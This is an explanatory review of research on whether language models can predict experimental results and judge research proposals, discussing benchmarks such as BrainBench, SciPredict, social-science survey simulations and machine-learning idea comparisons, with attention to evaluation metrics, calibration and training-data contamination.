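# Language models as predictors of experiment outcomes and reviewers of research proposals

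## What it means to judge research before it is run

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. That text includes much of the published scientific literature, so researchers have asked whether the models can judge research before it is carried out. They want the models to predict what an experiment will find and to assess whether a proposed study deserves the time and money.

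Research ideas need to be judged before they are run because language models can write them much faster than people can test them. An agent that Chenglei Si and colleagues built drafted 4,000 seed ideas for each topic before removing duplicates and ranking the rest, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). For *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether models propose the research that scientific communities go on to publish, six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals. By contrast, when 43 researchers each carried out one idea about language models for *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the work took 103 hours on average. At that rate, one person would need over 200 years of full-time work to test the 4,000 seed ideas for a single topic. Duplicates and clusters of similar ideas reduce that figure. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*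 (2026) found that agents' ideas are more similar to one another than human papers from the same areas are.

AI agents that write and run their own experiments save human labour. But even in automated research, implementing and checking an idea takes far more resources than proposing it, according to *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for managing such ideas. Someone or something therefore has to do triage, which means choosing the few ideas from a large pool that will get scarce researcher time, computing power or money. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) counts this selection among the main limits on science once hypotheses are easy to produce. The essay considers the objection that capable models should make selection easy too, since selecting is a form of reasoning, and replies that reasoning cannot supply a measurement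 nobody has made. How well a model can do without the measurement is an empirical question, and the answer depends on which judgement it is asked to make.

### Predicting an outcome and reviewing a proposal

Outcome prediction means using a description of an experiment's question and methods to state what it will find, before seeing the results. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tells a model the system under study, the conditions, the interventions and what was measured in a real physics, chemistry or biology experiment, and asks it to predict the outcome.

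Proposal review means judging how good or promising a planned piece of research is, usually by scoring it or comparing it with another plan. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers, who had no experimental results to go on, to rate model-written proposals on the research question, the expected deliverable and the approach.

Predicting an experiment's result is different from judging whether the experiment is worth running, as a made-up case from medicine shows. Suppose a sleeping pill works at 10 milligrams and a team proposes to test it at 11. A competent forecaster will say with perhaps 95% confidence that it works, and will nearly always be right about questions of this kind. But researchers would learn almost nothing from the trial. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides 0.29 bits of information on average when one answer is already 95% likely, compared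 with 1 bit when both are equally likely. Now suppose another team proposes to test whether the pill slows memory loss in dementia, and informed forecasters split evenly. Their forecast doesn't help predict the result, but the trial may be well worth running because either answer would change what doctors do. Uncertainty alone doesn't make an experiment valuable, since a coin toss also provides 1 bit.

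Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction about their own forecasts in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. A result that a model predicts with high confidence might be only an incremental advance, while one that contradicts the forecast might be a breakthrough. They worry that scientists will give up on studies when their own predictions contradict the model's.

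In machine learning, predicting a result and reviewing a proposal are nearly the same task. Projects there often aim for a higher score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, so correctly forecasting which method will score higher is most of a review. The rest is judging whether the benchmark was worth improving on. DeBardeleben lists plausibility, novelty, feasibility and expected information as grounds for choosing a hypothesis, and points out that they can conflict. Any judge that takes proposals one at a time can also miss a mistaken assumption that a whole portfolio rests on, because each project can still look plausible.

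### Getting a judgement out of a model

One method never puts a question to the model. It uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text X of t tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

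where p(x_i | x_{<i}) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. Lower means less surprising. If three successive tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.5. Replace the last token with one of probability 0.1 and it rises to 3.4.

Luo and colleagues took abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and made a copy of each with a different finding, for instance by changing "increases" to "decreases" and adjusting the rest of the text to stay coherent. They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice and the gap between the two perplexities as its confidence.

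The method needs the model's internal probabilities, which commercial interfaces typically do not provide, as Sehwag and colleagues note. Perplexity also depends on wording, not just substance, so the two texts have to be near copies of each other, as descriptions of rival results of one experiment can be. Two proposals by different authors are worded too differently, and the one in more conventional prose could score better regardless of merit.

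For proposals, researchers usually just ask. In pairwise comparison the judge model, meaning the language model that gives the prediction, score or preference, reads two items and picks one. Which item comes first can change the answer (an order effect), so Baig and colleagues show each pair both ways round and average. Turning many such preferences into a ranking takes a further step, and several systems borrow the Elo ratings of chess. Each item carries a score s, and the expected result of A against B is

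$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(s_B - s_A)/d}}$$

with d a scaling constant, conventionally 400 in chess. An idea with a score of 1600 should then beat one with 1500 in 64% of comparisons. Each actual comparison moves the scores according to how far the result departs from expectation. *LigBench* (2026) rates a new idea this way against related papers from three machine learning conferences, and stops when the idea's score settles.

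The number of comparisons grows quickly when every item is compared with every other. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) compares each pair in both orders, which takes n(n − 1) comparisons per judge for n items, or almost 16 million for 4,000 ideas. Si's agent ran a Swiss tournament, which pairs items that have similar records so far. Ten rounds with 4,000 ideas would take 20,000 comparisons.

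Rubric scoring takes even less work, because the judge reads one item at a time and scores it against written criteria. The rubric that Baig and colleagues wrote runs from 1, a typical idea from a language model, to 5, an idea at the level of a full-time experienced researcher. Scores can also show that a whole pool is poor, whereas a forced choice between two bad plans still produces a winner. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) makes the related point that grading and similar uses need absolute judgements.

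Even so, *SCAN* (2025), summarising earlier work, describes pairwise comparison as typically the more reliable method. Part of the reason is that separate scores often tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, and two thirds of the comparisons between similar answers were ties. In a separate set of matched pairs, asking directly which answer was better cut the share of ties from 60% to 4%. The gain may be smaller for research proposals.

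### What counts as the right answer

Evaluating a judge requires a reference label, which is the answer its judgments are compared with. The meaning of a high score depends on which label is used.

A measured result is the firmest kind of label for testing a judge, because it does not depend on anyone's taste. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) scores a judge on whether it can tell which of two methods did better on a set of benchmarks, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes 11,488 such pairs from 724 public leaderboards. But a single study can be noisy and may not replicate, as Luo and colleagues say of neuroscience. The label also exists only for work that somebody ran and reported, and it does not show whether the question mattered. Finally, the result depends on the implementation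 as well as the idea. Choi and colleagues built a separate auditor into their system because an agent may write code that does not carry out the idea, which would give the idea a score it did not earn.

Panel scores come closer to that. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and labels each with the soundness scores given by the conference's reviewers. Those reviewers saw the finished paper, including its results, while the judge model sees only a plan. This difference matters, because when Si and colleagues compared expert scores for the same ideas before and after execution, the correlation was weak in most cases. Acceptance decisions, which LigBench uses to sort its reference papers, are a coarser version of the same label. They show whether a paper met one conference's standard, but not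 how close a rejected paper came.

Citation counts measure attention. They take years to accumulate, are higher in crowded fields, and can be high for a flawed paper because critics cite it. IdeaTaste uses a related label, based on how closely a model's proposals resemble what the field published the next year. A good direction that everyone missed cannot get credit under this label. The loss may be small, since the expert reviewers in IdeaTaste gave their lowest ratings to ideas with no human counterpart.

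Expert preference is available immediately and can cover importance as well as soundness, but experts disagree. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared model-written proposals with ones derived from published papers, and they were unanimous on only 5–12% of pairs. A judge that matches the majority in such a case has matched only a weak consensus. It will also reproduce any mistakes the experts share.

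Alignment research depends heavily on this last label. It aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and the term here also covers the wider empirical work called AI safety research. Much of this work has no agreed measure of success, because nobody can safely test whether a powerful system misbehaves by releasing it into a situation where it could do serious harm. Researchers instead use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge what the results imply.

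Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call such tasks fuzzy and contrast them with crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on the correct answer. They count choosing research directions among the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Baig and colleagues accept human judgement as ground truth because no other ground truth is available for the hardest-to-verify work, and they use only cases where researchers agree. This removes noise but not the errors that researchers share. Some alignment work can be scored numerically. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports optimising against ten measurable failures, though it describes its tests as only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, avoid expert preference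 by having models design experiments that a second agent runs and scores, which was possible because they chose tasks with quick, easily verified results.

### Accuracy, rank correlation and calibration

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the item that is better according to the reference label. Guessing gives 50%. If the judge has to be right in both orders of presentation to get credit for a pair, guessing independently each time gives 25%. A score of 60% on a sample as small as TASTE, which has 92 pairs, has a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so it may not be distinguishable from guessing.

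Rank correlation compares whole orderings. If the true order of four ideas is A, B, C, D and a judge ranks them B, A, C, D, the judge has five of the six pairs in the right order and one reversed. Kendall's tau is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total, which here is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. It ranges from −1 for a full reversal to 1 for a perfect match. Without ties, tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. Spearman's coefficient, which is calculated from differences in rank, is 0.8 for the same case. A second judge that ranks the ideas A, B, D, C gets the same scores on both measures, but only this judge puts the best idea first, which would matter most to someone with money for one project.

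Pooling results can also make a judge look better than it is. Landesberg's GPT-5 scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Similarly, a judge of proposals that had learned only which fields tend to get high marks would show a positive correlation overall but be of no use for choosing between proposals in the same field.

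Calibration is the match between how confident a judge is and how often it is right. Of ten forecasts made with 80% confidence, eight should come true; if only five do, the judge is overconfident. Sehwag and colleagues have models report their own confidence. Luo and colleagues could not apply this strict test, because a gap between perplexities is not a probability. Instead, they sorted their cases into 20 bins by the size of the gap and checked that accuracy rose with it. That standard is looser, but it may be more useful for triage. A judge that answered "50%" every time would be perfectly calibrated on balanced pairs but would not help anyone choose between them. Suppose another judge is right on 60 pairs out of 100, including 18 of the 20 on which it is most confident. Its users can rely on those 20 and send the other 80, where it does little better than chance, to human reviewers.

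### Training cut-offs and contamination

All these measures assume that the judge does not already know the answer. If a result came out before a model's training cut-off, the date at which its training text ends, that text may include the result, and an apparent prediction may be recall. Researchers call this contamination. To avoid it, a benchmark for outcome prediction has to use results published after the cut-off of every model it tests. Sehwag and colleagues therefore accepted only papers from after 31 March 2025. This does not prevent contamination in models with later cut-offs, whose training text may include those papers.

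Publication dates are not a complete safeguard either, because results can appear earlier in preprints and conference talks. Luo and colleagues compared items from early and late 2023 and found that models did no better on the early ones. They also compared how well a model predicted each text (its perplexity) with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it, since a passage that the model predicts well but that compresses poorly has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed that pattern, but their abstracts did not. The check is weaker than it sounds, because for models with known training data, the values for articles inside and outside the training set overlapped heavily. Better evidence came from a small model that they trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding preprints and the test items. It still beat the human experts.

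Other benchmarks are designed to avoid contamination. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new tasks and keep them private. *IdeaTaste* freezes the literature at 2025 and compares proposals with papers from 2026, with a repeat planned for each publication cycle. Accusations of contamination can also be wrong. A commenter on *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that one of its figures showed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper from December 2025, two months after the model was released.

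## Predicting the results of experiments in neuroscience, the natural sciences and the social sciences

How well language models predict experiments depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Between 2024 and 2026, models beat neuroscientists by 18 percentage points at picking the real result from two options. Models also gave wrong answers to more than 70% of a set of questions in physics, chemistry and biology, but matched or beat human forecasters at predicting the effects found in American survey experiments.

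### BrainBench

The neuroscience result, from 2024, comes from BrainBench, the test that Luo and colleagues built from abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Its main set has 200 cases from papers published in 2023. Each case pairs a real abstract with a copy in which neuroscientists changed the finding, for instance by swapping the roles of two brain regions, but left the background and methods unchanged.

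The model's choice is the version with the lower perplexity. Both versions open with the same sentences, so the choice depends on the probability the model assigns to the reported results given the background and methods, and on how well the remaining sentences follow.

The 15 models averaged 81.4% on the test, while the 171 neuroscientists who took it averaged 63.4%, although they had ten years of research experience on average. On answers where the neuroscientists rated their own expertise in the top fifth, their accuracy rose only to 66.2%. Every model beat the human average overall and in each of the five subfields. The models dated from 2022 and 2023 and included Llama 2 and Falcon. Those with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did about as well as much larger ones. Versions tuned for conversation did worse than the base models they came from.

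Luo and colleagues then tested what information the models were using. A model's accuracy fell sharply when it was shown only the sentences containing the altered results, without the background and methods. It also fell when they replaced the results with sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. So the models were using information about the particular study, and familiarity with neuroscience prose explains only part of their success.

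The memorisation checks described earlier found no sign that the models had seen the answers. The team also trained small models from scratch on neuroscience. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, scored 63%, about the same as the experts. The largest, with 774 million, scored 72%, nine points below the average of the 15 bigger models. Luo and colleagues attribute this gap to model size and the quality of the training data.

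Every model's accuracy rose with its confidence, measured as the gap between the two perplexities, and the experts' accuracy also rose with their stated confidence.

The team also tried to improve a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples from one field. They trained Mistral-7B on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience articles from 2002 to 2022 and called the result BrainGPT. It gained 3% on BrainBench, or about six of the 200 cases. Luo and colleagues call the gain significant, but their statistical test compared the perplexity of the correct abstracts before and after training. The test shows that BrainGPT became better at predicting neuroscience text, but not that the six extra correct answers were more than luck.

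### What a choice between two abstracts can show

BrainBench is easier than predicting a result from a research plan, partly because a model only has to choose between the true finding and one false alternative, and doesn't have to produce the true finding itself.

The other reason is that scientists write abstracts after they know the results. They choose which earlier work, question and details of the method to include so that the finding follows naturally. If an abstract opens with a puzzle about the hippocampus, the study probably didn't find that the hippocampus was irrelevant. The altered versions keep the original opening, so a model can detect that the changed result doesn't fit it without being able to predict the result of the experiment. A plan written before the experiment contains fewer of these hints.

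The alterations may also leave traces, because one person patched an abstract that another had written as a whole. When Luo and colleagues had GPT-4 create 100 additional cases, their instructions listed mistakes it had made earlier, including edits that contradicted the conclusion and changes made in one place but missed in another. Human reviewers checked the finished cases, and the experts did not find the real abstracts easy to pick out, so any remaining traces must be subtle. But language models are well suited to detecting slightly unnatural sentences.

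The test with isolated sentences rules out only the simplest version of this worry, that a model could do as well just by spotting odd wording in the altered sentences. A model could also notice a clash between an altered result and the unaltered introduction. That requires the full abstract, as genuine prediction does, so removing the context hurts both and the test can't distinguish them. A stronger test would use a background and methods written by someone who doesn't know the results, or taken from a plan that the researchers registered before the study.

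BrainBench is also limited by its use of published results as the correct answers, because journals prefer some kinds of results to others. A model that had learned what neuroscientists tend to report would score well even on findings that later failed to replicate.

### Reversed text and mixed teams

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (Luo, Ramscar and Love, 2024), shows that the task requires little human-like reading. They trained the same small models on the same twenty years of neuroscience texts, but with each text reversed character by character, so that "Neuron" became "norueN". The text was more surprising to these models overall, but they did as well on BrainBench as the models trained on forward text, with a slight lead that was not statistically significant. The largest models of both kinds beat the experts.

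Probability theory makes this result less surprising. The probability of a whole text is the same whether one multiplies the conditional probabilities of its characters from first to last or from last to first, so a perfect model would rank two abstracts identically in either direction. But the result shows that a model can pick the published version without working from the method to the finding. It must have learned which findings go with which methods, and perhaps which wordings go together.

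If models and experts solve the task differently, different cases should be hard for each. In the original study, case difficulty correlated at about 0.75 between models, but at only 0.15 between models and humans. In the reversed-text study, the figures were 0.69 and 0.09. The correlations with humans are probably too low, because each expert judged only six cases from the main set, or about five answers per case. With so few answers, a case that 60% of all neuroscientists would get right could easily come out at 40% or 80%, and this noise weakens any correlation.

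When people and models work together, it helps if they make different errors. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) combined the experts' answers with those of three Llama 2 chat models using logistic regression, a standard way to turn several inputs into one probability. Each team member's choice counts in proportion to their confidence, so a hesitant expert has little effect on the team's answer and a confident one can overrule a model that barely distinguishes between the abstracts. The regression also learns how much weight to give each member.

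Adding a human improved every team of models, even though the human was less accurate than the models. When Yáñez and colleagues gave every answer the same confidence, the improvement was no longer reliable, so the expert helped mainly by being confident on the right cases. The test favoured the humans, though. It used the 100 cases made by GPT-4, where the gap between humans and models was smaller, and it left out the strongest models because a human can add little to a far superior model.

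### SciPredict

In SciPredict, published in April 2026, Sehwag and colleagues gave models the harder task of predicting results from a description of the experiment. Most questions had no list of possible answers. The 405 questions cover 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. Specialists read each paper, described the set-up and measurements, and wrote a question about the outcome. The work took 7,380 hours and cost $336,000, or about $830 per question.

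About 40% of the questions are multiple choice. One asks which of two species of capuchin monkey, given puzzle boxes and shared food, will be more tolerant of company and better at solving puzzles. Another 28% ask for a number. For example, a model has to predict how many decibels the output of a lithium niobate light modulator will drift in 16 minutes, and any answer from 7.2 to 8.8 counts as correct. The remaining 32% ask for an answer in words. One of these asks what happens to a beam of cold rubidium atoms when researchers increase the power of the trap that supplies it. Full credit requires saying both that more atoms flow and that their temperature barely changes.

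The 15 models scored between about 15% and 25% without help. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 25.3%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 23.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 20.6%. Human experts got 20.25%. Three quarters of them had doctorates, and each worked in a matching subfield.

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that some models exceed human performance, but the advantage of the leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, depends on chemistry, where it scored 26% and the experts scored 9%. In physics both scored 26%, and in biology they were about a point apart. The chemistry questions may be unusually hard for people, or this group of chemists may have been poorly matched to them. Finding out which would require testing a second group.

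The format of the questions made a large difference:

| Correct answers, no background supplied | Multiple choice | In words, full credit | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34% | 18% | 14% |

The multiple-choice questions have three or four options, so guessing would be right 25% to 33% of the time. The best models did only a little better than that, even though this was the easiest format. To check that the format was responsible for the higher accuracy, Sehwag and colleagues asked the same questions without the options. Accuracy dropped for essentially every family of models.

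Some of the scoring is strict. The marking scheme for one free-form question, about dopamine and the loss of learned fear in mice, has seven points. It covers what happens when researchers switch dopamine signals on or off in two parts of the amygdala, both during training and in a later memory test. A forecaster with an independent 80% chance of getting each point right would get all seven right only 21% of the time. When Sehwag and colleagues gave partial credit, Gemini 3 Pro's score on the free-form questions rose from 22% to 38%.

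The accepted ranges for numerical answers also vary widely. The modulator paper reported no margin of error, so the question writers applied a standard one of plus or minus 0.8 decibels. For a question about how fast charge rearranges in a light-sensitive electrode, the accepted answer is 0.0022 seconds plus or minus 0.002, so the top of the range is about twenty times the bottom. A score of 13% on numerical questions therefore doesn't distinguish near misses from answers that were far off.

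### Knowing which results are predictable

The larger difference between models and experts was in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. For each question, both rated how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment, on a five-point scale. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated impossible to predict and about 80% on those they rated very feasible. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% whatever rating they gave.

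One expert's answer shows how knowing of a close precedent can justify a high feasibility rating. The expert had to predict a ratio measured in collisions of gold nuclei at the STAR detector. The expert answered 0.4, the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40, and rated the question very feasible. To explain the answer, the expert gave a theoretical reason why the ratio should be no more than 1, then cited an earlier run of the same detector that had found about 0.4. On a question with no precedent and no governing theory, the same expert would know that the answer was a guess.

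Few questions were this predictable. The experts were right on only 20% of questions overall, so the top category, where they were 80% accurate, can contain at most about a fifth of the questions, unless their accuracy elsewhere was below 5%. Specialists could not predict the results of most experiments in the set, and they were aware of this.

The models' confidence ratings were much less informative, partly because several models reported high confidence in nearly every answer. The average rating was 4.7 out of 5 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B, compared with 3.0 for the experts, but Qwen was right only 17% of the time. Sehwag and colleagues used another model to classify the errors, and it labeled 44% of the wrong answers as showing false certainty and 54% as containing made-up information.

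Claude Opus 4.5's confidence varied more by answer format. It averaged 3.8 for multiple-choice answers and 2.2 for numerical ones, consistent with the model's higher accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Its confidence therefore gave some indication of which formats were hard, but, as with the other models, it did not reliably show which individual predictions to trust.

Sehwag and colleagues found that the models, like the experts, were more accurate on questions that experts had rated as predictable. A laboratory could therefore have a specialist rate each question first and consult a model only on those rated predictable. This would take expert time for every experiment, though rating a question may take less time than answering it.

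The comparison with human experts isn't perfectly fair, because the models had no web search, which might have let them find the published answer. The STAR expert cited particular figures in earlier papers, which suggests that at least some experts could consult the literature. A model that could search older papers but not the one in question might do better on both accuracy and confidence.

### What background knowledge changed

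The specialists who wrote the questions also listed facts that a forecaster would need, mostly from earlier studies that the paper cited. Giving models these facts raised their accuracy by about three percentage points on average (1.2 to 5.8 points, depending on the model). The best scores rose to 27.3%. Experts hardly benefited. Their accuracy rose from 20.25% to 20.99%, or three more correct answers out of 405.

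The models could already recall most of these facts. Sehwag and colleagues turned each fact into a question, and every model answered more than 70% of the questions correctly. When they then gave each model only the facts it had failed to recall, most models did worse than with the full list. Gemini 3 Pro scored 27.3% with all the facts, 24.4% with only the unfamiliar ones and 25.3% with none. The full list helped by identifying which of the facts a model could already recall were relevant.

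Models were usually less accurate when they wrote their own background notes before answering than when they had no notes. Adding their notes to the experts' list rarely helped.

Sehwag and colleagues suggest that the supplied facts fill in missing assumptions and narrow the range of plausible outcomes. The facts may also hint at the answers, because the people who chose them had read the paper and knew the result. The background for the modulator question includes a relaxation effect that makes devices of this material unstable, which points towards a large drift. The background for the mouse question includes the fact that one part of the amygdala drives attraction and the other aversion, which gives away much of the answer. Nobody can choose facts with this hindsight for an experiment that hasn't been run, so the scores without background are probably the better guide to real use.

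The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher. It is hard to infer how much higher from general progress, because accuracy on SciPredict correlated at only 0.46 with accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. General ability, as measured by that exam, therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation in SciPredict accuracy between models.

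### Survey experiments

The most favourable results come from the social sciences. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants in total. In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message, others read a different one or none, and everyone then answers the same question.

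Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 play the participants rather than forecast the result directly. They gave the model a description of a person, the text that person would have read, and the survey question, and it estimated the person's answer. They repeated this for a range of people in each group and compared the groups' average answers. For example, if simulated participants who read an argument for a policy rated the policy 3.4 out of 5 on average, and those who read nothing rated it 3.1, the predicted effect was 0.3.

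GPT-4's predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.85, matching or exceeding the accuracy of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, so the model was probably not just recalling results.

However, a correlation can be high even when the predictions are far off, because it doesn't change if every prediction is too big by the same factor. Predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points for true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points correlate perfectly. GPT-4 did tend to exaggerate effects. This matters little to someone choosing the most effective of several messages, but a researcher who relies on exaggerated predictions to decide how many participants to recruit will recruit too few to detect the real effect.

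Hewitt and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 346 effects from nine megastudies, which compare the effects of many interventions on the same outcome. Its predictions were less accurate than for the 70 unrelated experiments. A likely reason is that differences between topics no longer help, whereas across unrelated experiments a forecaster gains a lot from knowing that a vivid message about an unfamiliar subject shifts opinion more than a mild one about abortion. Interventions within a megastudy often differ little in their effects. Choosing between research proposals in one field is more like predicting results within a megastudy.

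A broader test from the same month, *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), used GPT-4 to simulate 154 psychology experiments from leading journals. The simulations reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Most of the simulated effects were too large. More seriously, when the original study had found no significant effect, the simulation found one 72% of the time, which makes this method of little help in deciding which interventions to drop.

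In *Identifying non-replicable social science studies with language models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulated participants could distinguish findings that had replicated from findings that hadn't. The results were promising for some models, but the test included only 14 studies, so a single changed verdict would move a model's accuracy by about seven percentage points.

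### Why the results differ so much

The main reason is that recognising a result is easier than generating one. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 20% to the true outcome of an experiment, 30% to another outcome, and 5% to the false outcome that a test writer chose. In BrainBench, it would pick the true outcome over the false one and be marked correct. In an open question, it would answer with the 30% outcome and be marked wrong. An accuracy of 81% on one test and 20% on another can therefore reflect similar knowledge.

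Differences between the sciences matter less than one might expect. SciPredict includes 19 questions on neuroscience, and biology as a whole was no easier for the leading models than physics. So the models' success on BrainBench can't simply mean that the life sciences are predictable. Survey experiments seem to be a special case, because the intervention is usually a text that the model can read in full, and the training data contains a great deal about how people respond to text. By contrast, the drift of a modulator depends on details of one device that no description fully captures.

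The studies also measured confidence differently, which may explain why their findings on it conflict. Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the model's internal probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked models to rate themselves. A model's probabilities could contain information about its uncertainty that its ratings do not reflect. Luo and colleagues also found that tuning for conversation reduced accuracy, and commercial chat models of the kind used in SciPredict have all had such tuning. It would be worth comparing both measures on the same questions, using open models whose probabilities are available.

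The three reference labels differ in how accurate a prediction must be. On BrainBench, a model only has to rate the published finding as more likely than one alternative, and for the survey correlations, its predictions only have to be larger where the effects are larger. SciPredict requires the stated result to be correct, often in several parts or within a narrow range. The first two are closer to what a funder needs for triage, because choosing between projects only requires comparing them. But the funder would be comparing different experiments, while BrainBench compares two possible results of the same one. Machine learning offers a more direct test, since researchers can run two competing ideas on the same benchmark and see which scores higher.

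## Predicting which machine learning idea will work

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues built a test of this kind in June 2025 for *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Each question describes a research goal, defined as a set of benchmarks, and two ideas for reaching it. The judge has to pick the idea that won on more of the benchmarks. For example, a question might compare two methods of jailbreaking, or getting a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse, on three benchmarks that measure how often an attack succeeds.

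The questions come from conference papers on machine learning, natural-language processing (NLP), computer vision and robotics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, extracted the goal, the competing ideas and the winner from the results tables, then summarised each idea without its results. Because researchers often describe their own method at length and the baselines (the existing methods they hope to beat) in a few words, Wen and colleagues took each baseline's description from the paper that introduced it. They compared ideas only within a single paper, because two papers may use different training settings. They also dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

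Sixteen students then checked the test questions against the papers. The most common mistake was about whether a higher or lower score was better. For instance, a high attack success rate is good for a jailbreaking method but bad for a defence. Over four rounds of checks on samples of 400 questions, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. This left 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea from after 1 June 2024, the training cut-off of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the main model in the study. Another 6,000 pairs from before that date served as training data.

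### Retrieval and fine-tuning

The system first searches for relevant papers. A language model writes a query, reads up to 15 papers, summarises each in relation to the query and discards the irrelevant ones. It repeats this until it has enough information. The search covers only papers from before June 2024, so it can't find the answer, but it may find earlier studies of similar methods or their components. In a trial on 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42% without papers, 39% with only abstracts, which made it favour older ideas, and 53% with summaries of whole papers.

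Fine-tuning helped much more. Even with retrieval, GPT-4.1 scored only about 51% on the full test before fine-tuning. After training on the 6,000 pairs with only the correct answer as the target, it scored 77%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo improved only from 45% to 54% with the same training, which suggests that the pairs contain no simple pattern that any model could learn. Wen and colleagues also tried training GPT-4.1 to reason before answering. They had it produce several chains of reasoning for each training pair and kept only those that reached the right answer, but a model trained on these scored 48%. They suspect that the reasoning was often unsound, since a weak judge sometimes reaches the right answer for bad reasons.

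### What guessing would score

The scores depend on an unusual rule. Many judge models show order effects, so Wen and colleagues present every pair in both orders and count a pair as correct only if the model picks the better idea both times. Under this rule, three judges with no skill get three different scores:

| Judge with no skill | Pairs with the same answer in both orders | Score under the rule | Accuracy if it sees each pair once |
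|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first idea | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Tosses one coin per pair and keeps the answer | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a judge gives the same answer in both orders on a share c of the pairs and scores s under the rule. On each of the other pairs it is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its average accuracy when it sees each pair once is

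$$s + \frac{1-c}{2}$$

Wen and colleagues describe models without fine-tuning, including OpenAI's o3, as no better than random guessing because they score around 50%. A score of 50% amounts to guessing only if the model almost never changes its answer when it sees a pair a second time. If GPT-4.1 was consistent on 80% of pairs, its score of 51.9% would mean that it was right on 65% of those, and it would get 62% of all pairs right if it saw each pair only once. On the same basis, the fine-tuned model, which scored 77%, would get between 77% and 88.5% right. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but part of the gain may come from more consistent answers rather than better judgement of ideas.

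### The comparison with experts

To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues chose 45 NLP pairs on five topics, including reasoning and alignment, and recruited five researchers for each topic. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The panels' majority votes were right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%).

With so few pairs, the 95% range is about 50% to 77% for the system and 35% to 63% for the panels. A proper test would count the pairs that only the system or only the panels got right. If the errors were independent, there would be about 15 that only the system got right and 8 that only the panels got right. Two equally good judges would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. However, the both-orders rule puts the system at a disadvantage, because the experts saw each pair only once. The system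 was probably better than the panels, but by an uncertain margin.

The experts found these pairs hard. They agreed with their own panel's majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement among reviewers at a large conference. But five people guessing at random would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts toward it. Even selecting the most accurate researcher on each topic after the answers were known raised overall accuracy to only 60%.

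### Possible shortcuts

A fine-tuned judge may have learned to favour ideas for superficial reasons. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer idea in a test pair had won or lost. A similar comparison by length showed a slight bias towards longer descriptions. They also added the names of famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of losing ideas, and accuracy remained similar.

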